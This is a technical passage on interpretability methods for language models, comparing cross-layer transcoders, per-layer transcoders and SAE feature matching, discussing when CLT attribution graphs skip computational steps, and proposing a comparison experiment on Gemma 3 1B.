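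Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". Such a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. A match based on decoder weights doesn't depend on the prompt, but it doesn't show that either latent is active on a given prompt.

A CLT also has connections that don't depend on the prompt. Ignoring attention, the "virtual weight" between two latents is the edge formula without the activation:

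$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

Most of these weights are hard to interpret because millions of latents share one residual stream, so nearly all of them overlap a little. Ameisen and colleagues checked about 150 million tokens and found that even among the very largest positive weights, many connected latents that never fired together. To filter these out, they multiplied each weight by how active $s$ is on average when $t$ fires, giving more weight to tokens where $t$ is strong:

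$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

If two latents never fire together, the result is zero, so the method discards cases where one latent always suppresses the other. The remaining connections were much easier to interpret, but their ranking depends heavily on which latents fire together.

An attribution edge is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test it by intervening. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence the graph predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. But they point out that direct edges almost have to pass such a test when attention is frozen, because the edge and the intervention use the same weights. The test is informative mainly about whether effects continue along a path of several edges.

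The results are weaker in a test that disturbed the CLT version of the model and the real model in the same way and compared the changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed considerably more with each further layer. Per-layer transcoders gave similar cosines. So a CLT graph is most reliable over a few layers, as is a chain of matches, though for different reasons.

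An attribution graph also assumes that the same latents stay active. Li's tests on TopK SAEs suggest that this assumption holds better for small changes than for large ones. Removing a latent usually changed which latents were active at the next layer, but reducing it by a tenth did so in only 19–25% of cases. Li didn't test CLTs, and Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs use JumpReLU, where whether a latent is active doesn't depend on its rank among the others.

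The transcoder's graph also doesn't explain attention patterns, because it holds them fixed. On a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku links the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier word, which is the interesting part of the computation. A flow graph would show even less here, since its links only connect features at the same token.

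Matching has its clearest advantage in training. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, a CLT latent would have 13.5 decoder vectors on average. A CLT with 2 million latents would have about 62 billion decoder weights, more than 20 times the model's own parameter count. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training it on a billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours. With equal training compute, they found CLTs better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as good on others.

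### When a CLT skips a step

A CLT learns to reproduce the output of every MLP, but it doesn't have to compute that output the way the model does. Suppose a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" at one layer, and a later MLP reads "Texas" and writes "the American South". A faithful CLT would use one latent that fires on Dallas and writes "Texas", and another that reads "Texas" and writes "the American South". But the Dallas latent also has a decoder for the later layer, so it could write "the American South" there directly. On texts about Dallas, both versions would predict the MLP outputs equally well.

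Training is likely to favour the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty for a latent with activation $a$ is

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\lVert d \rVert\, a\big)$$

where $d$ is all of the latent's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. If each vector has length one and the activations are small, the two faithful latents cost an amount proportional to $1 + 1 = 2$. The shortcut needs one latent whose joined vector has a length of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. For large activations the tanh levels off at 1, so the faithful version costs twice as much. The shortcut does require every Texan city's latent to write "the South" separately, but if those latents are active anyway, this adds little to the penalty.

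*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean network whose true circuit was known. The CLT represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, so it matched the network's behaviour but not its mechanism. The paper also finds that commonly used sparsity penalties can encourage this. Its evidence from real language models is preliminary. CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes lead to very different explanations of the same behaviour, but the true circuit is unknown in those cases, so the disagreement doesn't show which explanation is wrong.

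Per-layer transcoders can also learn a mechanism that differs from the network's, as a toy problem on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, shows with a network that computes absolute values. But a per-layer transcoder can't skip a whole layer, because it has to predict each MLP's output from that MLP's own input.

The Copenhagen prompt may be a real example of skipping. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and then Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't contain this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT is unfaithful to the model if the exchange also happens there. Lindsey and colleagues had warned of this risk when they first proposed using crosscoders to simplify circuits.

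In the Dallas example, the CLT graph would link Dallas to the South but leave out the intermediate step, Texas. A graph of matches would probably include Texas, since an SAE between the two MLPs should have a latent for it. But it would show Texas at one layer and the South at another, with no link from Dallas to either. Droste and colleagues found that decoder similarity usually misses this kind of link. Matching could also break the Texas feature into pieces if its direction drifted or the next SAE divided it up differently. Drift is less of a problem for a CLT because each latent has a separate vector for every layer.

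A latent that appears in the matches but not in the CLT graph might be a step that the CLT skipped, or it might represent something that the model computes but doesn't use on that prompt. Removing the latent from the residual stream would help distinguish these cases.

### A comparison on one model

No published study seems to compare a graph of matches, a crosscoder and a CLT on the same model. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* comes closest by testing how well matches predict the next layer, but that test doesn't show whether the resulting graph is right.

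The dictionaries for a proper comparison do exist. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released the following for Google's Gemma 3 models:

| Dictionary | Models | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs for the residual stream, attention and MLPs | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All |
| Per-layer transcoders | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All |
| Crosscoders | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Four |
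| CLTs | 270M, 1B | All |

McDougall and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders. On an acronym prompt for Gemma 3 1B, the CLT needed fewer latents than the per-layer transcoders to account for any given share of the influence on the output. The researchers list as open problems how to match persistent features across adjacent layers and how multi-layer dictionaries can help with this.

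The comparison is less independent than it looks because, to save compute, they initialized each crosscoder and CLT from single-layer dictionaries. Starting with the earliest layers, they chose some latents, found the most similar latents at later layers, and excluded those as duplicates. They measured similarity by the product of the earlier decoder and the later encoder. This procedure is itself a form of matching, and in the crosscoder they tracked, the decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their initial values. Agreement between these dictionaries and a graph of matches could therefore come partly from the shared starting point. A CLT trained from random weights would be a better control.

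Gemma 3 1B is the larger of the two models with all four types. An experiment could start with a CLT latent $s$ that writes to many layers and add up what it has written by each layer:

$$r_s^{\ell} = \sum_{k=\ell_s}^{\ell} d_s^{k}$$

This running total is the latent's direct contribution to the residual stream, so one can look for the residual-stream latent with the most similar direction at each layer. If the CLT latent and the matches describe the same persisting feature, the latents found this way should form a chain in the flow graph.

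Where the chain breaks, the first check is how often two SAEs trained on the same layer fail to match. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained with extra random seeds for this, but only at four layers and for one combination of size and L0, so most layers would need new SAEs. If breaks are more common than this baseline predicts, the CLT may have combined two different features into one latent.

The opposite disagreement, in which an active latent has no counterpart in the CLT graph, requires an intervention. On the Copenhagen prompt, one could find a Denmark latent of this kind in the middle layers, subtract its contribution from the stream, and measure the change in the model's answer. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would serve as a control. If removing the Denmark latent's contribution changed the answer much more than the control did, the CLT graph probably left out a step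 in the model's computation. The test is worth running with attention both frozen and free, since a CLT graph makes predictions only for the frozen case.

The published crosscoder for Gemma 3 1B could contribute less because it covers only layers 7, 13, 17 and 22. It can show whether a feature persists across a gap of four to six layers, but not at which layer within the gap a chain of matches goes wrong.
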